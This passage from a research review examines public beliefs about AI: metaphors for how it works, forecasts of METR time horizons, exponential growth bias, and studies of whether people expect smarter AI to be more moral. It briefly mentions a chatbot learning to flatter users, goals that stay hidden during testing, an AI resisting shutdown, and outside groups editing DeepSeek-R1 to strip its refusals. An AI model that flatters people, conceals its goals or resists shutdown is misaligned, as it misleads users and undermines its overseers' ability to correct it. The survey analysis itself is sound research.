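Multiple-choice questions can make a vague idea look like a firm belief. Someone who has never thought about how a chatbot works still has to tick a box, and may choose "database" because the word is familiar. Interviews and open questions avoid this problem, but researchers then have to decide how to sort the answers.

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, which Dreksler and colleagues also used. After removing answers that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 categories.

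The largest categories of metaphor were tool (10%), brain (10%), search engine (9%), assistant (8%) and robot (8%). Search engines and libraries together made up about 14% of the metaphors, far below the 45% who chose the database in the Searchlight survey. Part of this gap must come from the format, since many people who wouldn't think of a database unprompted might pick it from a list of four options.

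Very few people described AI as something that learns its behaviour. Children accounted for 4% of the metaphors and animals for 2%. One respondent compared AI to a dog learning tricks from a trainer who demonstrates them and rewards good attempts. This is close to how developers refine a model after its first stage of training. Another respondent described "a computer predicting the next word" and added that it had no understanding.

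Many answers to the question of how AI works described what AI is like to use. Comparing AI to an assistant who makes mistakes, or a friend with no emotional depth, does not show whether someone thinks it runs on rules, stored answers or learned patterns. The share of metaphors that implied something human-like rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines declined. People may have thought less about mechanisms as chatbots became easier to talk to.

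Interviews allow researchers to ask follow-up questions, unlike written surveys. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews with chatbot users about how ChatGPT handles what they type. Four of them treated it as something close to magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Others thought it runs a live keyword search of the internet, or of a database drawn from it, and then combines the results. Some expected written rules to play a part, and one assumed that people were helping to produce the responses. All these ideas also appear among the wrong answers in the Searchlight survey, so those answers seem to reflect misconceptions that some people actually hold.

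People who know some programming have these misconceptions too. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports interviews with students who had been asking a language model, called Charlie, to write code. Thirty thought vaguely that it picked out keywords, and another 16 thought it used keywords to fetch code from a dictionary or database. Some had correctly noticed that their requests worked better with technical vocabulary, and concluded that Charlie needed the right word to find the right entry. More likely, the model had learned from text in which programmers use such words around working code. The students' explanation fitted everything they had seen, which may be why experience with chatbots does so little to correct it.

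Older interviews found less specific ideas. The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues, interviewed 25 people across the United States in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (O'Shea, Conklin and colleagues, 2021) describes two common assumptions. One is that technology is virtuous, which leads people not to look for bias in it. The other is that technology competes with humanity and is gradually moving toward a takeover. The brief traces these ideas partly to science fiction and partly to deeper beliefs about intelligence and human nature. The researchers wanted the public to pay more attention to AI's role in inequality, and they treated the fear of a takeover as an obstacle to that. Alignment researchers might object to this fear less, but a fear that comes from films could be a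 poor basis for an argument about how AI is trained.

### Programmed and trained systems

The 33% who said that programmers wrote down the rules gave an answer that is true of most software people have used. Programmers of such software decide in advance what it should do in each kind of situation. When a system is trained instead, developers write the procedure by which it learns, and its behaviour results from that procedure and the data.

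Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot praises terrible business plans. If programmers wrote the chatbot by hand, its code contains a rule that amounts to "when the user describes a plan, call it promising". An engineer could take a while to find the rule in a large program, but can then delete it and confirm that it is gone.

If a chatbot that flatters users is a language model, nobody wrote a rule telling it to do so. In one common method of post-training, people compare the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts its parameters toward the answers they prefer. If the raters slightly preferred praise to criticism, many small adjustments may have taught the model to flatter users. The company can train the model again with better examples, instruct it to be blunt or filter its replies. It can then test the chatbot on many business plans, but it can't confirm the fix by reading the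 code.

Post-training changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the picture of safety training as a layer on top of a neutral machine. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has political censorship in its parameters as well as filters in its official app, so removing the filters would leave the censorship in the parameters unchanged. Because the company published the parameters, outside groups could modify them. Some trained the model further on factual answers to questions it used to refuse. Others located the parameters most associated with censorship and edited or removed them. Both reported far fewer refusals, with the model's other abilities largely intact.

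So developers can sometimes remove learned behaviour, even though nobody wrote it as a line of code. But the groups working on DeepSeek-R1 knew what they were looking for, and could check whether they had succeeded by asking the model about Taiwan. Ngo and colleagues warn about unintended goals that have no visible effect during testing, which would be much harder to find.

Hand-written rules don't remove the alignment problem altogether. Bostrom's machine for calculating pi has a simple, explicit goal and does exactly what its programmers told it to do, but it is dangerous because it takes steps toward that goal that they didn't foresee. To find programming reassuring, a person must also assume that the programmers understood the consequences of what they wrote and can still change it later. The first assumption is doubtful for any complicated program, and the argument about shutdown is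 a reason to doubt the second.

### Does a belief in programming make people less worried?

People who think programmers write an AI system's behaviour will plausibly worry less about losing control of it, but none of these studies tests that. The nearest survey item comes from Eom and colleagues, who asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither.

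The respondents had just read a description of generative AI that said it learns patterns and structures from existing data. Many people evidently see no conflict between learning from data and doing only what one is told. They may have taken the statement to mean that a chatbot waits for a request before it answers, which is usually true. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that they think AI follows hand-written rules.

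Believing that generative AI only does what humans tell it to doesn't rule out concern, either. In the same survey, about 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences. At least 11% of the sample must have agreed with both statements (41.5 + 69.5 − 100), which is more than a quarter of those who agreed with the first. A machine that follows orders can still do harm if the person giving them is careless or malicious.

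The Searchlight data could show whether people who believe in written rules have different attitudes toward AI, since the pollsters asked the same respondents about both. But age would complicate the comparison. Older people were more likely to believe in the rules, and in the survey by Eom and colleagues, 44% of those aged 65 and over called AI very or extremely risky to society, compared with 57% of those aged 18 to 25. Believers in written rules could therefore be less worried about AI even if the belief itself had no effect.

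An experiment could separate the two by teaching a random half of the participants how training works. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a suitable video that contrasts older chatbots, which followed strict hard-coded rules, with language models, which learned from large amounts of text and predict one word at a time. The researchers studied which mental capacities people would attribute to the models, not whether people thought developers could correct them.

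Learning how AI is trained might not alarm people. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, some people compared AI to a child fondly, and one described it as happy to help and proud of its work. People who picture AI this way already accept that it learns its behaviour. They may conclude that it only needs a good upbringing, since most children turn out reasonably well even though parents can't edit their minds directly.

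## How fast and how far do people expect AI to improve?

Parents have about eighteen years to raise a child. If AI improves as quickly as the alignment argument's third premise allows, developers could have much less time than that to correct a system that has learned the wrong goals.

### Questions about compute and data

Specialists who expect fast progress often point to scaling, but no published survey seems to have asked the public whether more computing power or more data makes AI more capable. The closest question comes from a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a think tank interested in the moral status of AI, in which 64% of Americans supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. The premise that a large enough data centre could train such a system was built into the question, so people could answer without having a view on it.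 Almost as many, 63%, supported a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI when the question didn't mention data centres.

Pollsters have a practical reason to avoid asking about training compute. The question would need a few sentences of explanation, which could easily give away the answer. Eileen Yam, a research director at Pew, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew asks the general public about high-level attitudes and "nothing terribly technical". Her team wouldn't even use the term "algorithmic bias".

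Forecasts are the best available substitute, but they show only what people conclude about AI progress, not how they reached that conclusion. For example, someone may expect superhuman AI within five years because of a film, without ever having heard of compute, while someone who knows the scaling laws may expect progress to stall when funding runs out.

### How long until AI can do a day's work?

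The most precise public forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on AI risk, helped fund the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

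Panelists forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR's tasks are all done on a computer and range from small operations in ordinary software to research engineering in machine learning, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The survey used the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the more widely quoted 50% horizon because it requires a system to succeed more often. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

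Panelists estimated how long it would be at the end of 2026 and when it would reach 8 hours, roughly a working day. The table's first two rows give each group's median answers. The other rows are calculated from those answers, using the midpoint of each year.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year it reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
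| Implied doubling time until the end of 2026 | 8 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Implied doubling time after that | 7.4 years | 2.8 years | 1.3 years |
| When steady growth in a straight line would reach 8 hours | spring 2029 | autumn 2028 | summer 2028 |

The groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 differ by half an hour, but their forecasts for when AI will reach the 8-hour mark differ by nine years. The public's forecasts rise from 3 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in the middle of 2037. That is log₂(8/3) = 1.42 doublings in 10.5 years, or one doubling every 7.4 years.

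METR's long-run estimate was that time horizons double every seven months, but recent growth has been faster. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), calculates from METR's January update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. These rates are for the 50% horizon, but if the 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would go from 3 hours to 8 in less than half a year.

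The medians come from separate questions, so the 7.4 years may not describe any actual person's forecast. For example, if three people answer "2 hours, 2029", "3 hours, 2040" and "5 hours, 2037", the medians are 3 hours and 2037, a combination that none of them gave. But the forecasts are slow even without combining the two answers. About half of the public expected an 8-hour horizon in 2037 or later. Starting from the actual horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, reaching 8 hours in mid-2037 would require a doubling every 4.6 years.

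The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that. The chart therefore can't show whether later models have improved at the same rate.

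The panelists who represent the public are unusually patient, and probably more interested in forecasting than most people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of about 1,400, mostly people who had taken part in earlier forecasting projects that lasted several weeks. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys. The researchers recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school, then weighted the answers to match the US population. The summary of the 2026 survey doesn't give the number of public respondents, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 1,022 took part in the panel's second survey.

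Carelessness probably doesn't explain why the public forecast slow progress. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. The public also expected less progress than the experts did on most of the panel's earlier questions. For example, the median member of the public thought that generative AI would assist with 10% of US working hours by 2030, while the median expert said 18%.

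It is less clear what the panelists knew about past growth. Murphy and colleagues say the questionnaires provide background and historical figures where available, so respondents probably saw the 1.5-hour starting point. The published summary doesn't say whether they also saw the earlier values. If they didn't, they can't have misjudged the shape of the growth curve from the data they were shown.

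### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people a series of numbers or a graph and asked them to estimate a later value by intuition.

In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later, the series reaches about 22,000. A person who keeps adding the last increase, 93, would guess about 600. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The errors got worse when the series grew faster, and explaining exponential growth to people beforehand didn't improve their estimates.

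*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) found the same bias in forecasts of COVID-19. People in many countries saw several weeks of real case numbers and predicted how many cases there would be some weeks later. Those in countries at a later stage of the outbreak underestimated more, so living through rapid growth evidently hadn't taught them to expect it. People did better when they saw the past cases as raw numbers instead of a graph.

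METR's measurements show how large the error could be for AI. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. GPT-5, released 164 days later, had a horizon of 214 minutes. Suppose someone with only these two figures wants to predict the horizon in early February 2026, 182 days after GPT-5's release.

- **A straight line** adds the same number of minutes per day: 214 + 154 × (182/164) ≈ 385 minutes, or 6.4 hours.
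- **Constant percentage growth** multiplies by the same factor per day: 214 × (214/60)^(182/164) ≈ 878 minutes, or 14.6 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The exponential forecast was too high by about a fifth, and the straight-line forecast was too low by almost half.

These two models come from different companies and were chosen to illustrate the calculation. They don't establish a trend, and another pair could have produced a much better or worse forecast. The 60- and 214-minute estimates also predate a correction in March 2026, when METR revised its method and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

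*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be "another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", but offers no data on what the public expects. The paper extends the seven-month doubling in task length to 2030 and describes the result as AI 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. A system that can do tasks 5,000 times as long isn't obviously 5,000 times as capable, and the paper leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world work.

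Exponential growth bias is well established for numbers that people can see, but most people have never seen time-horizon data for AI. Their evidence of progress is that this year's chatbot gets something right that last year's got wrong, and nobody has studied how they turn such experiences into forecasts.

### Do people expect AI to level off?

People can understand exponential growth and still predict a slowdown. Trees, epidemics and the speed of passenger aircraft all grew quickly and then stopped growing.

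In the panel, the public's median forecast is that the horizon will grow by 1.5 hours between 20 April and the end of 2026, or about 2.1 hours a year. At that rate, it would reach 8 hours in spring 2029, but the public's median date is 2037, eight years later. Assuming linear growth would give too late a date if growth is exponential, but this rough calculation suggests that the error wouldn't be large enough to explain the public's answer.

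The experts' date is also a year or two later than a straight line would suggest. Only the superforecasters' date, 2028, matches the line. Respondents might expect progress to slow down. They might also have answered the two questions without comparing them, or allowed for some chance that AI never gets to 8 hours, which would make the median date later. Or they might have chosen a later year because such long tasks are difficult to measure. Without the respondents' own explanations, we can't tell from the medians which of these possibilities apply.

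There are good reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* itself predicts one in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters in an earlier round of the panel attributed the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble. If investors lost confidence, compute would grow more slowly even if the scaling laws still held.

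Experts also take the possibility of slow progress seriously. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues gave a panel of experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and asked which one the panel would eventually choose. On average, the experts gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, argues against reading these figures as the probability of each scenario, because the question was about how panelists would vote. As the post also points out, the slow scenario includes some contested advances, such as a general household robot, so an expert who chose it wasn't necessarily predicting that AI would stop improving.

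So far, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term predictions that could be scored by mid-2025, taken from an earlier tournament about risks to humanity. Superforecasters and subject experts had both underestimated AI progress, although they were substantially more accurate overall than educated members of the public. Following AI progress professionally doesn't reliably prevent this error either. A METR researcher who published predictions for 2026 on 14 January thought a month later that those about software engineering were "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

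This record is a reason not to assume that a slowdown is close, but it can't rule one out, because exponential trends that eventually flattened had also continued past the dates when some people predicted they would stop.

The public may also expect AI to level off near human ability. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll based on 2,000 interviews for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that few Americans expect a quick step from expert-level to superhuman AI. People who don't expect that step could accept rapid progress up to human level and still doubt the alignment argument.

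### Earlier forecasts were much shorter

In the 2026 panel, ordinary people expected less from AI than specialists did, but older surveys found the opposite.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their 2019 report.

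Zhang and Dafoe compared these answers with a 2016 survey of AI researchers by fitting a curve to each person's three probabilities and averaging the curves. By this method, the public gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, and the researchers by 2061. The researchers had answered a stricter question, about machines better than all humans at all tasks, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain the 35-year gap. Their 2017 pilot study had asked other Americans about AI as intelligent as an average human, and the median answer was a 44% chance within ten years.

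The 54% may be weak evidence of what people expect, because it is close to 50%, which many people choose when they have no idea. Respondents with computer science or engineering degrees gave 50% for the same date, and the middle half of the whole sample ranged from 30% to 70%. The survey was also done four years before ChatGPT, so people's answers can't have come from watching chatbots improve.

By 2023, the public expected advanced AI even sooner. In a Sentience Institute survey, the median American expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The researchers didn't define these terms because they wanted to record what the terms meant to people. Respondents had rarely used the terms, so they probably didn't distinguish much between them, and probably used "five years" to mean "fairly soon". Taken literally, their answers would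 put general intelligence three years before human-level intelligence and imply an extremely fast takeoff, with no time between human-level and superhuman AI.

Another result from the same survey programme supports that reading. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, asked when sentient AI would arrive. The median answer was five years in both late 2021 and 2023. Anthis and colleagues report that timelines got shorter overall, but the median expected arrival date moved from about 2026 to about 2028.

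Experts may do something similar over longer periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon", in which forecasters place general AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The evidence comes from a small set of historical predictions, but it would still be unwise to treat either group's dates as the result of careful extrapolation.

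The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In May 2024, a year after the five-year forecast for sentient AI, Dreksler and colleagues asked Americans when there would be a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, and the median answer was 2050. When asked instead how likely it was by 2034, the median respondent said 30%. Sentience and subjective experience mean nearly the same thing to researchers, and it is hard to believe that the public pushed back its expectations by twenty years while chatbots were improving.

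The panel's 2026 questions differ from the older ones in much the same way. Respondents can imagine whatever they like when asked about "superintelligence", whereas "software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, completed 80% of the time" describes a demanding test that a system either passes or fails. People may give short dates for the first and long dates for the second without having changed their minds about AI. The samples also differed, so the contrast between 2023 and 2026 isn't evidence that Americans have become more sceptical.

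A question without a date avoids some of these problems. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 US adults how likely it was that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 67% thought this at least moderately likely, including 40% who thought it at least highly likely, while 15% thought it not at all likely. Most of the public accepts something like the second premise of the alignment argument, that machines can surpass human intelligence. However, the question didn't define "intelligent", so the results don't show what respondents meant by it.

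### Why people say AI is moving too fast

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and about 16% weren't sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Other polls had similar results, once the answer options are taken into account. In early May, YouGov (2026) polled 1,549 adult citizens for *The Economist* and reported that 71% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 2% "too slowly", which leaves no room for anyone who was unsure. Three weeks later, YouGov found 65% for "too quickly", 22% for "about the right pace" and 1% for "too slowly", which leaves 12% unaccounted for. The drop from 71% to 65% is therefore not evidence that concern fell. Among people who chose one of the three paces, the share saying "too fast" or "too quickly" was 71% in the first poll and 74%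 in the second, compared with 75% in Pew's survey.

The public's belief that AI is moving too fast is compatible with its expectation that AI won't handle a day's programming until 2037, because "too fast" compares the speed of AI with the speed people would like. A person can expect modest progress and still think it is more than schools, employers or Congress can cope with.

Public confidence in those who should control AI is low. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten weren't confident that companies would develop it responsibly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly and only 36% were confident in the government's ability to regulate it. People who hold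 both views may care less about how many months a doubling takes than about whether anyone is in control of AI.

According to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People with exponential growth bias would be surprised like this repeatedly, because their forecasts would keep turning out too low. They could complain about the speed of past progress and still underestimate future progress. But superforecasters and METR's own researcher were also surprised, so surprise doesn't prove that someone misunderstands growth.

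Surprise doesn't seem to have changed the public's outlook much either. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the forecasting panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among people who answered both times, the public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, compared with 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

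Differences by age are the clearest sign that people who say AI is moving too fast aren't forecasting how capable it will become. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Yet in the Rethink Priorities survey, older adults were substantially more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. The two surveys were three years apart and asked different people, but if "too fast" meant that AI would soon overtake us, older people should have been the least likely to say it. Women in the Rethink Priorities survey were also more sceptical than men that AI would become more intelligent than people, but more in favour of a pause in AI research.

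Rethink Priorities also found that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with everyday worry about AI than expecting it to become more intelligent than people was. Persuading someone that superhuman AI is coming may therefore not make them more worried. Some experiments have tested this by telling people when to expect superhuman AI.

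## Do people expect a more intelligent AI to be a more moral one?

Someone can expect superhuman AI within a few years and still not worry about it if they assume that anything so intelligent would also be good. This assumption conflicts with the fourth premise of the alignment argument, that high intelligence does not guarantee good values.

*Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how common the assumption is. In nine studies, four of them pilots, Myers and Everett described imaginary AI systems and people to 3,895 participants and asked what they would expect of each. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans before collecting the data, which left them less freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. For the five main studies, they recruited people in the UK through Prolific.

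### OmegaAI and Tom

In Study 1a, 695 people each read about one character, either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. They read that experts had tested the character thoroughly and rated one trait, either intelligence or morality, as extremely high or very low. Intelligence meant the ability to reason, understand the world, learn and solve problems. Morality meant making good decisions, caring about others, not harming them and knowing the right thing to do. Participants then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the character to be, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

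People who read that the character was highly intelligent expected it to be more moral than did people who read that it was unintelligent. The description accounted for about 11% of the variation in morality ratings, leaving aside differences between Tom and OmegaAI (partial eta squared = 0.11). With two groups of similar size, this corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.7. These figures cover both characters, so people don't make this inference only about machines. People also expected a highly moral character to be more intelligent.

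In Myers and Everett's Study 1b, 739 people rated a character that was very low in one trait, read about a breakthrough that raised the trait enormously, and rated the character again. One character, Tom, takes a pill that makes him superhumanly intelligent. Another, OmegaAI, benefits from an advance in machine learning. The published regression coefficients imply that the increase in intelligence raised Tom's morality rating by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

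OmegaAI may have gained more because people saw no morality at all in a very unintelligent AI. Two pilot studies reduce this problem because their AI started out comparable to current models. Participants still rated it as more moral after its intelligence increased, whether the text presented it as a language model or as a more general autonomous agent. Myers and Everett acknowledge a flaw in another of their pilots, which described an AI's intelligence through a breakthrough in vaccine research, so participants could have called it moral because vaccines save lives. Later studies described intelligence in general terms.

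The descriptions may still have suggested an answer. The questions began by restating the character's intelligence, and participants had little else to judge its morality by. In the augmentation studies, participants could also guess that the researchers expected the second rating to differ from the first. Such guesses can't explain the result in Study 1a, where each participant saw only one description. A single question about morality is a crude measure, although Myers and Everett got similar results when they asked people to compare the character with an average person.

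All five main studies also used the same two characters. Experimental Philosophy, which published the paper, normally requires at least three distinct versions of a story, so that a result doesn't depend on the details of one. The pilots provide some of that variety.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A person who calls OmegaAI moral might mean that it knows what is right, or that it cares about doing it. Myers and Everett call these moral competence and moral motivation. Their example is psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and understand moral rules well without feeling motivated to follow them.

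People can reasonably expect moral competence to increase with intelligence, since a more capable system should be better at learning rules and predicting who will get hurt. Alignment researchers can accept this, because their argument depends only on the claim that moral motivation may not increase too.

Studies 2a, 2b and 3 replaced the question about morality with six others. Three measured competence: how much the character knows about moral norms, how well it can predict whether its actions will turn out well or badly, and how well it can explain why an action was right or wrong. The other three measured how motivated the character is to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

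They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the character is working towards, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Many of the Americans Sternberg questioned in 1981 counted social virtues as part of intelligence, so they would have expected an intelligent person to have them. Participants who kept to the definition they were given did not have this reason to expect OmegaAI to be kind.

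In Study 2a, 353 people each read about one character of high or low intelligence. They mainly expected a more intelligent character to know more about right and wrong (moral competence), but they also expected it to care more (moral motivation). The partial eta squared was 0.50 for competence and 0.16 for motivation, or roughly d = 2.0 and d = 0.9.

Study 2b repeated the augmentation with 362 people. Ratings of moral motivation rose by d = 1.07 for OmegaAI and d = 0.56 for Tom. Each person gave a rating twice, so d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of people who read about OmegaAI rated its motivation higher the second time, compared with about 71% for Tom.

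In Study 3, 365 people rated directly how the breakthrough had affected the character, using sliders from -50 ("drastically reduced") to 50 ("drastically increased"), with 0 for no change. On average, they expected moral motivation to increase for both OmegaAI (d = 0.92) and Tom (d = 0.89). This is the best evidence that people endorse the inference when someone spells it out. However, people may have moved the sliders partly because the question was about the effects of a huge breakthrough.

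Myers and Everett conclude that people link intelligence to morality more strongly in AI than in humans, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the link itself. In Studies 2a and 3, greater intelligence affected expectations of moral motivation about equally for the AI and human characters.

The fairness question may also have measured something other than caring. It asked how motivated the character was to be unbiased and impartial, so a participant could give a smart AI a high score just because they expected it to decide consistently.

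People can expect a smarter AI to be more moral than a simpler one and still think a person would be more moral than either. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 Americans rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. The average was 2.62, a little below the scale's midpoint of 3, which meant "somewhat". Participants in Study 2a also credited Tom with more moral motivation than OmegaAI.

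### Possible explanations

One explanation is the halo effect, in which one good quality leads people to assume others. A simple halo would improve every rating, but participants were more selective. They expected moral competence to rise more than moral motivation, and those in Study 3 expected a smarter OmegaAI to be more dangerous. The halo effect could still explain part of the expected increase in moral motivation.

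Participants may also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers gave it decent goals. If its goal is to help people, a version that is better at reaching its goals will help them more. Myers and Everett doubt this explanation because the breakthrough in the story concerned only intelligence, and participants made the same inference about Tom, whom nobody designed. But the story didn't specify OmegaAI's goals, so participants had to make their own assumptions. Someone who assumed good goals could expect a smarter OmegaAI to do more good and still accept the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

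People could also think well of AI because it isn't greedy. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) proposes that people see fewer ulterior motives in an AI that applies moral rules than in a human who does, since a machine doesn't crave wealth, status or power. This might make people trust AI in general, but it doesn't explain why a more intelligent AI seems more moral, since an unintelligent AI isn't greedy either. But it could lead people to reject the fifth premise of the alignment argument, even though that premise doesn't require a machine to crave anything.

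### When people know an AI's goals

No independent team seems to have repeated the OmegaAI studies. The closest related research is about warmth and competence, which many psychologists consider the two main dimensions on which people judge each other. Warmth includes friendliness, honesty and good intentions, and competence is the ability to act on one's intentions.

*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants. McKee worked at DeepMind, which develops AI. In one study, 154 people rated real systems on a five-point scale. They gave game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and virtual assistants such as Siri almost the same score for competence (3.65 and 3.68), but rated the game-playing systems lower for warmth (2.66, compared with 3.11 for the assistants). People tended to rate a system as warmer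 the more they thought its interests matched their own.

In another of these studies, 1,040 people played a game with an AI for small sums of real money. Each player received ten tokens and could send any number of them to the other, who received five times as many. Each player would end up with 50 tokens if both sent everything and 10 if both kept everything. A player who kept everything while the other sent everything would have 60. The researchers had trained some versions of the AI to share more than others, and participants rated the more generous versions as warmer. In the first round, participants sent more tokens to an AI that seemed warm, while its apparent competence made no detectable difference.

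Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied a player's described intentions and skill separately. They told each of 400 Americans that the other player was either a human or an AI, wanted what was best for either the participant or itself, and had a skill of either 1/10 or 10/10. Participants could send the player up to ten tokens, which the researchers tripled, in the hope of getting some back.

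| Other player's intentions | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what is best for the participant | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Wants what is best for itself | 4.9 | 3.5 |

Skill mattered much less than intentions (partial eta squared 0.01 compared with 0.10), and there was no sign that a selfish player's skill made up for its selfishness. Each token was worth only a penny. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from such games, because AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do.

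In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), McKee, Bai and Fiske had people play a different game with cooperative and selfish AI agents. Players preferred the cooperative agents, but also preferred agents that seemed incompetent to ones that seemed competent. Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that players may have associated competence with selfishness, which would be the opposite of what participants inferred about OmegaAI.

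Participants in these games had some information about what the AI was trying to do, whereas Myers and Everett's participants knew only how intelligent OmegaAI was. People may treat intelligence as a sign of goodness mainly when they have no better evidence. If so, alignment arguments might override this inference, because they usually explain how an AI system could acquire bad goals.

Comparisons between existing systems give mixed results. *The silicon service spectrum* reports that people saw moderately competent chatbots as warmer than extremely competent or incompetent ones. *Human Enthusiasm and Perceived Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study in China, found that people rated language models as more competent than humans but no warmer. Neither result contradicts the OmegaAI studies. Real products also differ in style and purpose, and a chatbot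 can seem cold without being immoral.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) is more relevant to the question about morality. Participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, and they attributed more moral agency to those they saw as having more mental agency, roughly the ability to think and plan. But moral agency usually means being capable of right and wrong and responsible for one's actions, so attributing more of it to an AI doesn't mean expecting the AI to behave better.

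### Is the inference a mistake?

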